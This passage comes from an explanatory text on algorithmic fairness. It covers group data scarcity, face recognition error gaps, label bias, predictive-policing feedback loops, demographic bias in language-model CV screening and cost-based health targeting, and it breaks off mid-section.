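The data may also include many people from a group who are unlike the group as a whole, as when an office's files cover only claimants who were already under suspicion. Adding more examples of the same kind can then make the system less accurate. Rolf and colleagues trained a system to recognise malignant skin lesions on images pooled from several studies. One of these, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images (44%), all of benign lesions. On images from the other studies, the system's AUC (the chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one) was 0.890 when it was trained on all the images and 0.905 when it was trained without SONIC.

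### How a group's error falls as its data grow

Rolf and colleagues also measured the effect of changing a group's share of the data. They used five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions in older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, online students with more and less schooling, and the incomes of men and women in a US census. In each, they kept the total number of training examples constant, varied the mix from all one group to all the other, and tested the resulting rules on both groups.

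Overall error barely changed across the middle range of group shares in the data, while the error for each group often changed considerably. Overall error rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the skin images. A developer who watches only overall accuracy can therefore miss a large change in how well the system works for one group.

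To describe these curves, the researchers fitted a formula to each group:

error ≈ *a*/*m*ᵖ + *b*/*n*ʳ + *c*

Again, *m* is the number of examples from the group and *n* is the total number of examples. The first term is the error that only more data from the group can reduce, the second is the error that data from any group can reduce, and *c* is the error that remains however much data there is. The exponents *p* and *r* determine how quickly the first two terms shrink.

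For the animal photographs, *p* was 0.47 and the other two terms were close to zero, so halving the error would take about 4.4 times as many animal pictures. For older skin patients, *p* was only 0.20, and halving the error (measured as 1 minus the AUC) would take about 32 times as many images of older patients. Adding images of younger patients barely improved results for older ones, whereas younger patients did benefit from a larger collection overall. In the book, student and income data, the total number of examples generally mattered more than the number from the group. These figures are rough because quite different values of *p* and *r* can fit the same curve almost equally well, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading them too literally.

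The formula implies that a developer with a fixed number of examples to collect should sample small groups at more than their share of the population, even if the only goal is average accuracy. Each extra example from a group reduces that group's error by less than the one before, so the next example from a small group reduces its error by more than the next example from a large group reduces the large group's. If the groups differ only in size, average error is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(*p* + 1). With two groups and *p* = 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the examples, because √0.1 is a third of √0.9. This result assumes that all groups have the same exponent, but the fitted exponents often differed.

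### Face recognition since *Gender Shades*

Faces are the best-known case of a gap that people attribute to scarce data. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. They first examined two collections that researchers used for testing such programs and found that 80% and 86% of the people in them had lighter skin. In one of the two, darker-skinned women made up just 4.4%. So they built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 the programs made these errors:

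| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the collection but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Comparing only men with women, or only darker with lighter skin, would have understated the programs' error rate for darker-skinned women.

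To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the difference, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and included many people of each skin type. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. But none of the companies disclosed its training data, so the study could only infer the cause of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that skin colour might not be fully responsible, because it may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

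The companies' response gives some support to the scarcity explanation. Rolf and colleagues, citing a 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, report that companies collected more data on the groups with high error rates, which reduced those errors and often raised overall accuracy. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had published what else they changed.

Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition programs, and its 2019 study of demographic differences used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. A recognition program computes how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the similarity is above a cut-off. In a *false match*, the program links photographs of two different people, and in a *false non-match*, it fails to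 link two photographs of the same person.

False non-matches and false matches tend to have different causes. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's page on its continuing tests, false non-matches depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and under-representation in the training data is one possible reason. If a group has too many false non-matches, an auditor should therefore check the cameras before collecting more training photographs.

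The differences in false matches were still large in 2026. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, presented results for one recent program in June of that year. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, compared photographs of different men aged 20 to 35, using a single cut-off for the whole world:

| Both men born in | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
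| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The program was about 15 times as likely to confuse two Ghanaian men with each other as it was to confuse two Polish men. It confused a Polish man with a Ghanaian man at most about once in a million comparisons, so a test that paired people at random would have hidden much of the problem. How often such errors lead to a wrongful stop depends partly on the cut-off the police choose for their searches.

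*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that face recognition error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations, but differences between groups remain. According to the report, a more balanced training set would help but is hard to achieve. Developers collect millions of images from the internet, often without knowing who is in them, and researchers haven't established which aspects of appearance cause the differences. A training set with a balanced share of "Asian" faces, for instance, could still include few Koreans or Vietnamese. Earlier research cited by Buolamwini and Gebru found that programs developed in Western countries did better on Western faces and those developed in Asia did better on Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. But without access to the companies' training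 data, outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from some groups being scarce in that data.

### Medical images: when balance makes no difference

Researchers who control the training data can test the scarcity explanation directly. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) did so in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, with chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lungs and with photographs of skin lesions. They started from models that had already learned the task from a random part of the data, then trained each model's final stage further on 11 mixes of the same size. A given group's share of the mix ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

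Only some groups needed their own data. The X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its further training used only their X-rays or none of them. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training included none from that source. The researchers could not use the usual warning signs to predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data. Patients with support devices accounted for less than 20% of the original X-rays, yet increasing their share did not reduce the model's error on them. Groups on which the original model performed badly did not reliably benefit either.

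Alloula and colleagues propose a different predictor. A model of this kind converts each image into a list of numbers before making its decision. If healthy patients from two groups produce similar lists, and so do sick patients from the two groups, then an example from one group teaches the model about the other as well. The researchers measured the difference between groups on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They proved that if this difference is at most ε, and two versions of the model share the same way of converting images, then changing the mix of groups cannot change one group's accuracy by more than

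2ε + the change in overall accuracy.

If ε = 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, the group's accuracy can change by at most five points. The proof gives only an upper limit, but in the experiments the measured difference between groups correlated well with how much a group gained from a larger share.

In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or ethnicity had little effect, but balancing it by type of procedure or X-ray angle raised average accuracy across groups by two to three points. If one ethnic group mostly attends a hospital with different equipment, that equipment may cause an apparent gap between ethnic groups.

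These results don't show that a group can safely be absent from the start. In the main experiments, the models had already seen some patients from every group before the further training. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the mix of groups mattered more, with effects up to ten times as large. They also used broad categories such as white and non-white, which could hide a smaller group that needs its own data. They moved a fixed number of examples between groups, whereas an organisation that collects more data usually adds to what it has.

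### Three ways to check

The easiest check is to count the training examples by group and label together. A lender may think 1,000 past loans to members of group B are enough, but if only 12 of those borrowers defaulted, the system has just 12 examples of default to learn from in that group. The auditor should count people rather than records, because a system can learn little about everyone else from 500 photographs of ten people.

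Counts can still make a dataset look better or worse than it is. They would have overstated the value of SONIC's thousands of benign lesions, and they would have suggested a problem for X-ray patients with support devices, who gained nothing from a larger share. Counts also depend on categories chosen in advance, so a collection with many Black faces may contain hardly any with dark skin.

A *learning curve* shows whether more data from the group would help. The auditor keeps group A's examples constant, trains the system with increasing numbers from group B, and measures the error each time on the same B cases, none of which the system saw in training. The invented figures below show two possible results:

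| Examples from group B | Error in B, if scarcity is the problem | Error in B, if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 24% | 29% |
| 200 | 19% | 29% |
| 400 | 15% | 29% |

In the middle column, each doubling removes about a fifth of the error. If that continued, 1,600 examples would bring the error just below 10%. In the right-hand column, collecting more of the same data would waste money, and the auditor should look for a missing feature, a rule that is too simple or unreliable labels. Splitting the error into bias, variance and noise can help to tell these causes apart.

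Each point on the curve needs several repetitions with different random samples, because a few unusual people can shift the result when the group is small. Extending the curve far beyond the data is also risky. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to decide how to divide a later collection between two genres. On average, their method gave the worse-off genre a lower error than sampling equally or in proportion to the population, without raising overall error. But across ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre varied between 0.02% and 4% when the new collection was as large as the pilot, and between almost nothing and 82% when it was eight times as large. A falling curve can also mislead if the labels for group B are wrong in a consistent direction, because more data will teach the system to reproduce the mistakes more faithfully and its measured error will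 fall.

The auditor can also train on rebalanced data and see whether the gap closes. To rebalance the data, the auditor can discard examples from the larger group, repeat examples from the smaller one, or give the smaller group's errors more weight in the average. In the example of rules X and Y, counting each person in group B nine times would make training choose rule Y without any new cases. If the gap closes, the data already supported a rule that worked better for the smaller group, but ordinary training did not select it.

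Discarding examples from the larger group can narrow the gap in error rates by making the system worse for that group without improving it for the smaller one. Cutting group A from 900 examples to 100 might raise its error from 5% to 15% while group B's stays at 20%. The auditor should report each group's error, not just the difference. Repeating the smaller group's examples or giving them more weight keeps all the data but adds no information, and it makes the result depend heavily on a few individuals. If a group makes up 10% of the population but 1% of the data, matching the population means counting each of its examples ten times, including any with wrong labels. The test data must also contain no copies of training examples, or the system will be tested on cases it has already seen.

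Rolf and colleagues found that weighting helped most when a group was very scarce, but generally helped less than starting with a suitable mix of data. Weighting made little difference to the predictions about students and incomes, and it increased the error for the book reviews.

### Oversampling successful minority applicants

A rebalanced sample may have equal numbers from each group and still reproduce the old difference in outcomes. The hiring study mentioned above, *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities*, tested whether changing the outcomes in the training data would help. It used data on 2,501 applicants for service jobs at one US organisation. The organisation had advanced 60% of white, 46% of Black and 37% of Hispanic applicants to the next stage. US regulators commonly treat a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a sign of adverse impact. Here the Black rate was 77%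 of the white rate and the Hispanic rate was 62%.

The researchers trained 9,702 models to predict these decisions from questionnaires, transcripts of recorded interviews or both. In some of the training samples they repeated successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or generated artificial ones resembling them, until all groups had the same success rate or the minorities had a higher one. They then tested the models on real applicants, with these results for the most accurate type of model:

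| | Original training data | Equal success rates in training |
|---|---|---|
| Black selection rate as a share of the white rate | 71.5% | 74.7% |
| Hispanic selection rate as a share of the white rate | 61.1% | 64.9% |
| Agreement with the organisation's decisions | 70.6% | 69.3% |

Removing the whole difference from the training data thus removed only a small part of it from the predictions. Also making the groups equal in size raised the ratios by about one percentage point. Adding artificial applicants worked about as well as repeating existing ones.

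Scarcity was an unlikely explanation, since 28% of the applicants were Black and 19% were Hispanic. The models received only what applicants had said or written, not their ethnicity. If white applicants more often gave the kinds of answers the organisation had rewarded, a model that rewarded the same answers would keep favouring white applicants. The small loss of accuracy is also less worrying because the study measured accuracy as agreement with the organisation's past decisions. It had no data on later job performance, so it can't show whether the rebalanced models chose worse employees.

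### Too much data and the risk of surveillance

A group can also be harmed by over-representation. Suppose 5% of claims are irregular in both groups, but the benefits office has checked 1,000 claims from group B and only 200 from group A. It will have found 50 irregular claims from B and 10 from A. A system that ranks neighbourhoods by the number of irregular claims found there will send investigators mostly to group B, and their findings will become the next round of training data. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* describes the same loop in systems that predict crime from arrests, and cites research in which adding crimes reported by residents weakened the loop. If the benefits office divided the number of irregular claims by the number of checks, it would find a rate of 5% in both groups.

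People whom a system serves badly may have good reason not to supply more data. Rolf and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, noting that targeted collection can subject a group to more surveillance or bypass its consent. The objection is particularly serious for face data. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 investigation that found that US police face recognition networks covered at least 117 million people, and that police were more likely to stop African Americans and run face recognition searches on them. So a group may be scarce in a program's test data and still be a frequent target of its searches.

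More accurate recognition would reduce some of the harm. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face recognition errors, most of them of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the harm also depends on where the cameras are installed. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods, so customers there would have faced more searches even if error rates had been equal across groups.

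The objection to collecting more data from a group is weaker when people volunteer their data for a service they want, such as a better reading of their own X-rays, and can refuse without losing access to it. An organisation can also use a learning curve, which plots error against the number of training examples, to limit how much data it asks for. If a group's error stops falling after 400 examples, accuracy does not justify collecting 40,000. If the error never falls, the organisation should stop collecting the group's data and look for another cause.

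## When recorded outcomes reflect past treatment

A system trained on thousands of examples from every group can still learn false or unfair patterns from the outcomes recorded for them. Those outcomes may be wrong, for example when arrests are used to measure offences or a biased manager's ratings are used to measure performance. They may also be accurate but worse for one group because of earlier disadvantage. People often call both problems "biased data", but correcting the records fixes only the errors and leaves the disadvantage in place.

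### Wrong records and accurate ones

Suppose two ethnic groups run food stalls in a city, and 20% of the stalls in each group break a hygiene rule. Inspectors visit a random half of group A's stalls and a random quarter of group B's. The city's file lists every stall without a recorded breach as clean, including those nobody visited.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
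| Stalls that break the rule | 200 | 200 |
| Stalls inspected | 500 | 250 |
| Breaches recorded | 100 | 50 |
| Recorded rate | 10% | 5% |
| Breaches per inspection | 20% | 20% |

A model trained on this file wrongly learns that group A's stalls are twice as risky as group B's. It can learn this without data on ethnicity if the groups trade in different districts. The usual accuracy check doesn't reveal the error because the cases held back for testing come from the same file. The model predicts breaches at 10% of group A's stalls and the file records breaches at 10%, so the prediction looks perfect. Adding ten more years of such records would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

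Dividing breaches by visits, as in the last row, gives the true rate only because the inspectors chose stalls at random. If they had visited group B's stalls only after complaints, they might have found 100 breaches in their 250 visits, and group B's breach rate would have looked twice as high as group A's.

Now suppose a lender's records are correct. In both groups, 15% of borrowers with little in savings default, compared with 5% of other borrowers. Because of past discrimination in jobs and housing, 70% of group B and 10% of group A have little in savings, so the groups' default rates are 12% and 6%. Better data can still help individuals, because a lender that knows borrowers' savings can stop treating the 30% of group B who have more savings as risky. But the average predicted risk stays twice as high in group B, because the difference in savings is real.

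With many datasets, researchers can't tell which situation applies. In the hiring study described above, *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, biased screeners or real differences in preparation could explain the lower success rates of Black and Hispanic applicants. Telling these explanations apart requires a separate measure, such as later job performance.

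### Selective labels

Selective labels are a problem with loans as well as with unchecked benefit claims, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Similarly, employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed, and courts can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended.

Selective labels can distort the picture in either direction. In this invented example, the two groups are equally creditworthy, but loan officers distrust group B and demand more of its applicants:

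| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Loans granted | 800 | 400 |
| Loans repaid | 700 | 380 |
| Repaid, as a share of loans | 87.5% | 95% |
| Repaid, as a share of applicants | 70% | 38% |

If the lender trains a model only on borrowers, group B looks safer because only its strongest applicants received loans. Counting each rejection as a bad outcome instead makes group B look far riskier. Both conclusions are false, and the repayment records omit the 420 members of group B who would have repaid but were turned down.

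The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the old rule would reject and see how many repay. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* raises two ethical questions about such experiments: whether one group bears most of the burden, and how much more slowly an organisation learns if it avoids experiments it considers wrong. A default costs the lender money and can leave the borrower in debt. A lender could limit the harm by offering only small loans to people just below the cut-off, but it would learn nothing about applicants further below it.

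### Feedback loops and predictive policing

In the feedback loop described earlier, a benefits office sent most of its investigators to the group it had already checked most. A wrong record can also persist under a less extreme policy, such as dividing inspections in proportion to predicted risk. Suppose the city with the food stalls divides next year's 750 inspections this way, using the model's predicted risks of 10% for group A and 5% for group B. Group A's stalls will again receive 500 visits and group B's 250, and the new records will seem to confirm the model.

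*Predictive policing* software uses past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied an algorithm published by one vendor, PredPol, to drug crimes in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

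Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In another simulation, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The crime it predicted in the targeted places then rose relative to the rest of the city.

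Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests, that people don't always take drugs where they live, and that the company did not forecast drug crime at all. Lum responded in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She wrote that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because surveys offer an independent measure of it. These are reasonable answers, but the study remains a simulation. It shows that such an algorithm can pass on and amplify a bias in police records, but it does not establish how much harm PredPol did in any city that used it.

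A loop can also arise when officers record crime accurately wherever they go, as Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, a city has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each crime recorded so far, coloured by neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Let *n*ᴀ and *n*ʙ be the numbers of balls, and λᴀ and λʙ the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

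*n*ᴀλᴀ / (*n*ᴀλᴀ + *n*ʙλʙ)

With 90 balls for A, 10 for B and equal crime rates, this chance is 90%, so nothing corrects the initial imbalance. In the long run, A's share settles at a random level that depends on the starting numbers, not on crime. The distortion is worse when crime rates differ. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, nearly all patrols eventually go to B, although B has only 52% of the crime.

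Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. If reports count as much as police discoveries and reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B about 54% of patrols in this example, close to its share of crime. But residents who distrust the police may report less, so the reports can be skewed too. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the loop seemed to persist even when residents reported many crimes.

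The researchers' remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover, depending on how often they patrol each place. If police spend 90% of days in A and the rest in B, the city keeps each crime found in A with 10% probability and each crime found in B with 90% probability. Ninety days in A then carry the same weight as ten days in B. In a simulation of two Oakland neighbourhoods, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol to the one with more crime, while the corrected urn came close to that neighbourhood's true 57% share of crime. The correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate in the places they patrol, so it may fail if they stop more people in one neighbourhood than in the other.

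### CV screening: from Amazon's tool to language models

Hiring is a common example because many employers have years of past decisions on which to train a model. Amazon abandoned an experimental CV-screening tool in 2018 after internal audits found gender bias, as Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi recount in *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025). In *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Timnit Gebru cites the tool as an example of training on past data and warns that the decisions of such tools become training data for the next version.

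Many employers now use language models to read CVs instead. A language model learns from a large body of general text, and its developers then train it further to respond in the ways they want, which is called post-training. An employer's past decisions may play no part in either stage, so gaps in that employer's past hiring are a poor guide to what the model will do.

Researchers test these models by changing an applicant's name or stated gender while keeping the qualifications constant. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to offer invented applicants a phone interview for about 6,000 real US jobs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked a similar question but added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave six open models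 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked them to choose between a man and a woman with equal qualifications.

Other experiments included pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 whether to hire each candidate and, separately, how much to offer. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions that suggested different genders and ethnic groups. The results conflict:

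| Experiment | Gender favoured | Ethnic group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 model | Men, by 1.9 percentage points | White, by 2.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Women, by up to 5.8 points, or neither | Black, by up to 3.0 points, or neither |
| Karvonen and Marks | Women | Black |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Men in most models | Not tested |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Women for hiring, men for pay in most models | Not tested |
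| Keita and colleagues | Men, by 1.0% to 2.8% of salary | Varied by model |

The 2023 model's preference for white names was about as large as the 2.1-point gap that a field experiment with over 83,000 applications had found among US employers. Later models did not follow that pattern. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Like Gao and colleagues, they suspected that post-training meant to remove bias had caused this. That explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by comparing the same model before and after post-training.

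The age of the model does not explain all of the variation. In the Indian experiment, the share of jobs for which a model chose the woman ranged from 1.4% to 87.3%, although the six models were of similar size. Results also depend on what the model is asked. Models that preferred to hire women still tended to offer them lower pay, although the overall pay gap in that experiment was under three cents on the dollar. Reporting results separately for gender and race can also hide how models treat people who belong to more than one group. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises research in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage.

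Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests. But when they added company details or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. There was no sign of this in the models' written reasoning. Removing names didn't prevent bias either, because attending a college with mostly Black students could still affect the decision.

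Results also depend on what the researchers change. In the salary experiment, the male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues tested these separately on 300 CVs, name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the pay gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, and wording accounted for the rest. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared men's and women's CVs with a CV with no name. Some models rated both lower than the CV with no name and others rated both higher, which a test comparing only men with women would have missed.

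An employer therefore has to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and job descriptions, and repeat the test when the model changes. The newest model Gao and colleagues tested dates from April 2026. US courts are also starting to hear cases about such systems. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The judge did not decide whether the claims are true.

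### Checking the labels

Testing against the same records can't reveal label bias, so an auditor needs evidence from outside them. The easiest step is to trace each label to the person who produced it. The auditor should find out what that person could see, who chose the case for checking, and what the file records about people nobody checked. If two of a company's thirty managers gave most of the poor ratings that women received, the auditor should examine those ratings more closely before anyone trains a model on them.

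The auditor can then have independent reviewers label a random sample of cases again. The sample must include both favourable and unfavourable labels, because a biased investigator can overlook irregularities in one group as well as imagine them in another. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 checked claims from each group, and reviewers re-examine a sample of each kind:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
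| Originally labelled irregular | 200 | 120 |
| Share of these that reviewers uphold | 70% | 90% |
| Originally labelled in order | 800 | 880 |
| Share of these that reviewers find irregular | 2% | 5% |
| Estimated number truly irregular | 140 + 16 = 156 | 108 + 44 = 152 |

The recorded rates of 20% and 12% become 15.6% and 15.2%, so almost the whole gap came from the labels. Such estimates are uncertain when samples are small. If the 2% represents 2 claims out of 100, the true number of missed irregularities in group A could be from about 4 to 56.

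Reviewers should not see the claimant's group, the original label or the system's score. Researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. The participants showed little bias without recommendations, but their choices were biased when the recommendations were. The file itself can also bias reviewers if the original investigator recorded only what supported the conclusion.

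Another check is to compare recorded outcomes with a second measure that depends less on human judgment. Lum and Isaac used a health survey in place of police records, and a company could compare managers' ratings with sales figures. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites research that used mobile phone movements to estimate how many drivers were speeding. Even after adjusting for actual speeding, the researchers found that police had issued tickets at different rates across neighbourhoods. The second measure needs checking too, since sales figures, for instance, depend on which salespeople were assigned the best customers.

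None of this reveals what happened in cases that nobody examined, so the most informative check is to inspect people at random. If the city from the first example inspected 400 randomly chosen stalls in each group and found 80 breaches in each, both rates would probably lie between 16% and 24%, and the supposed twofold difference in risk would disappear. Random inspections burden some people who have done nothing wrong, but they spread the burden evenly, and an organisation needs only enough to estimate each group's rate.

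### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding features can make a model worse when errors in the labels follow a pattern. Developers often include every available feature because they assume extra information can't hurt. That assumption is generally sound if the label errors are random and unrelated to the features.

Consider two people with two past arrests each. One lives in an area where police make an arrest for half of all offences, the other where they do so for a quarter. The first has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If the average is four in both areas, and people with unusually high numbers tend to move back towards the average, the second might commit six next time. The forecasts then point in opposite directions:

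| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Expected future offences | 4 | 6 |
| Expected future arrests | 2 | 1.5 |

Adding the area to the model improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of offences, so a developer who measures accuracy against arrests will keep the feature. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derived a general condition for leaving a feature out. Suppose that, among people with the same values for the model's other features, the feature is positively correlated with the recorded outcome but negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. If the feature enters the model linearly, leaving it out then gives a lower average squared error on the true outcome.

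Developers rarely know how a feature relates to the true outcome. The researchers had real rearrest data for 25,918 people but had to simulate actual offending. Leaving out the area helped if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, but hurt if they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. They had better evidence from health data in which cost was used as a proxy for need. A model with 128 features found more high-need patients than one with 150, and enrolled more Black patients. The researchers advise developers to collect the true outcome for at least a small sample and use it to decide which features to include. Where that is impossible, developers can test a range of plausible assumptions.

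Group membership can be a useful feature when the inputs are biased but the outcome is not. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Suppose that, among students who go on to earn the same college grades, the letters average 7 out of 10 for one group and 6 for the other. A model that isn't given race will underrate the second group, but adding race as an input lets the model learn to correct for the one-point gap. If college graders share the teachers' bias, however, including race helps the model reproduce that bias. It is also unclear whether US law would allow a college to use race in this way.

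### Is it discrimination to predict an unjust gap accurately?

Some gaps will remain after every check because the outcomes really differ, as with the borrowers who had little in savings. Whether a decision based on a prediction that reflects such a gap is discriminatory depends partly on what equal opportunity requires. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes a narrow, a middle and a broad view of equal opportunity.

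The narrow view requires a decision-maker to treat people the same if they are now similar in the ways that matter for the decision, so a lender that applies one standard of risk to everyone does nothing wrong, even if it rejects a larger share of group B. The middle view requires the decision-maker to discount differences caused by injustice, for instance by judging an applicant's exam results in light of the school they attended. The broad view places the duty on society, which should fund schools and other institutions so that people of equal ability and ambition have equal prospects, with taxpayers bearing the cost instead of the lender.

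The main argument for the middle view is that ignoring the cause of a difference compounds the original injustice. If discrimination left a family without savings, and a bank refuses them a loan because they have no savings, the first wrong becomes the reason for a second disadvantage. The argument is hard to defend if applied without limit, because it could require a bank to lend large sums to people who can't repay. It is more convincing when the decision-maker can make up the difference, as when an employer can teach a missing skill on the job. It also fits insurance, where many people think an insurer should not charge more for an illness the customer could not avoid.

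Acting on the middle view can also be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted and the city feared a claim of indirect discrimination. In 2009, the US Supreme Court ruled that the city had acted illegally towards the firefighters who had passed. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, use the case to show how reducing one kind of discrimination, direct or indirect, can lead to the other.

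Patty and Penn also discuss theories in which the decision-maker helps to create the gap. Suppose a course costs $1,000 and prepares people for a job that is worth $5,000 to them, but employers can't easily verify who has learned the skills. Employers expect group B to be less skilled, so they hire half of the trained applicants from group A but only a tenth of those from group B. The course is then worth $2,500 on average to someone in group A and $500 to someone in group B, so people in group B sensibly don't take it. Group B ends up less skilled, as employers predicted, but the two groups started out with the same ability and the employers' expectations produced the difference. An employer in that position can't defend its decisions on accuracy alone.

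## When design choices yield unequal results

A developer with a representative sample and correct records can still build a system that disadvantages one group. Someone must decide what the system predicts, which features it receives, whether to use one model for everyone, what training optimises, where the cut-off lies and what happens to the people above it. Any of these decisions can create a gap between groups, and usually the developer could have decided differently.

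### The target

Suppose a health insurer wants to offer extra nursing to its sickest patients. It ranks them by the predicted cost of their care, because it already has every bill. Doctors provide $1,000 of care per illness to patients in group A but only $700 to patients in group B, who live further from clinics. A group A patient with seven illnesses costs $7,000, and a group B patient needs ten illnesses to cost as much. If the insurer admits everyone whose predicted cost is $7,000 or more, it turns away group B patients with seven, eight or nine illnesses while admitting group A patients who are no sicker, even if the bills and predictions are accurate.

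Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in a commercial system that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The system scored patients by predicting their next year's medical costs from insurance claims, and its developers had left race out. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

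The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the score for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Among patients with equal numbers of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers cite earlier work suggesting that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients may explain why Black patients received less care.

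To test whether the target was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. They kept race out each time and changed only the target:

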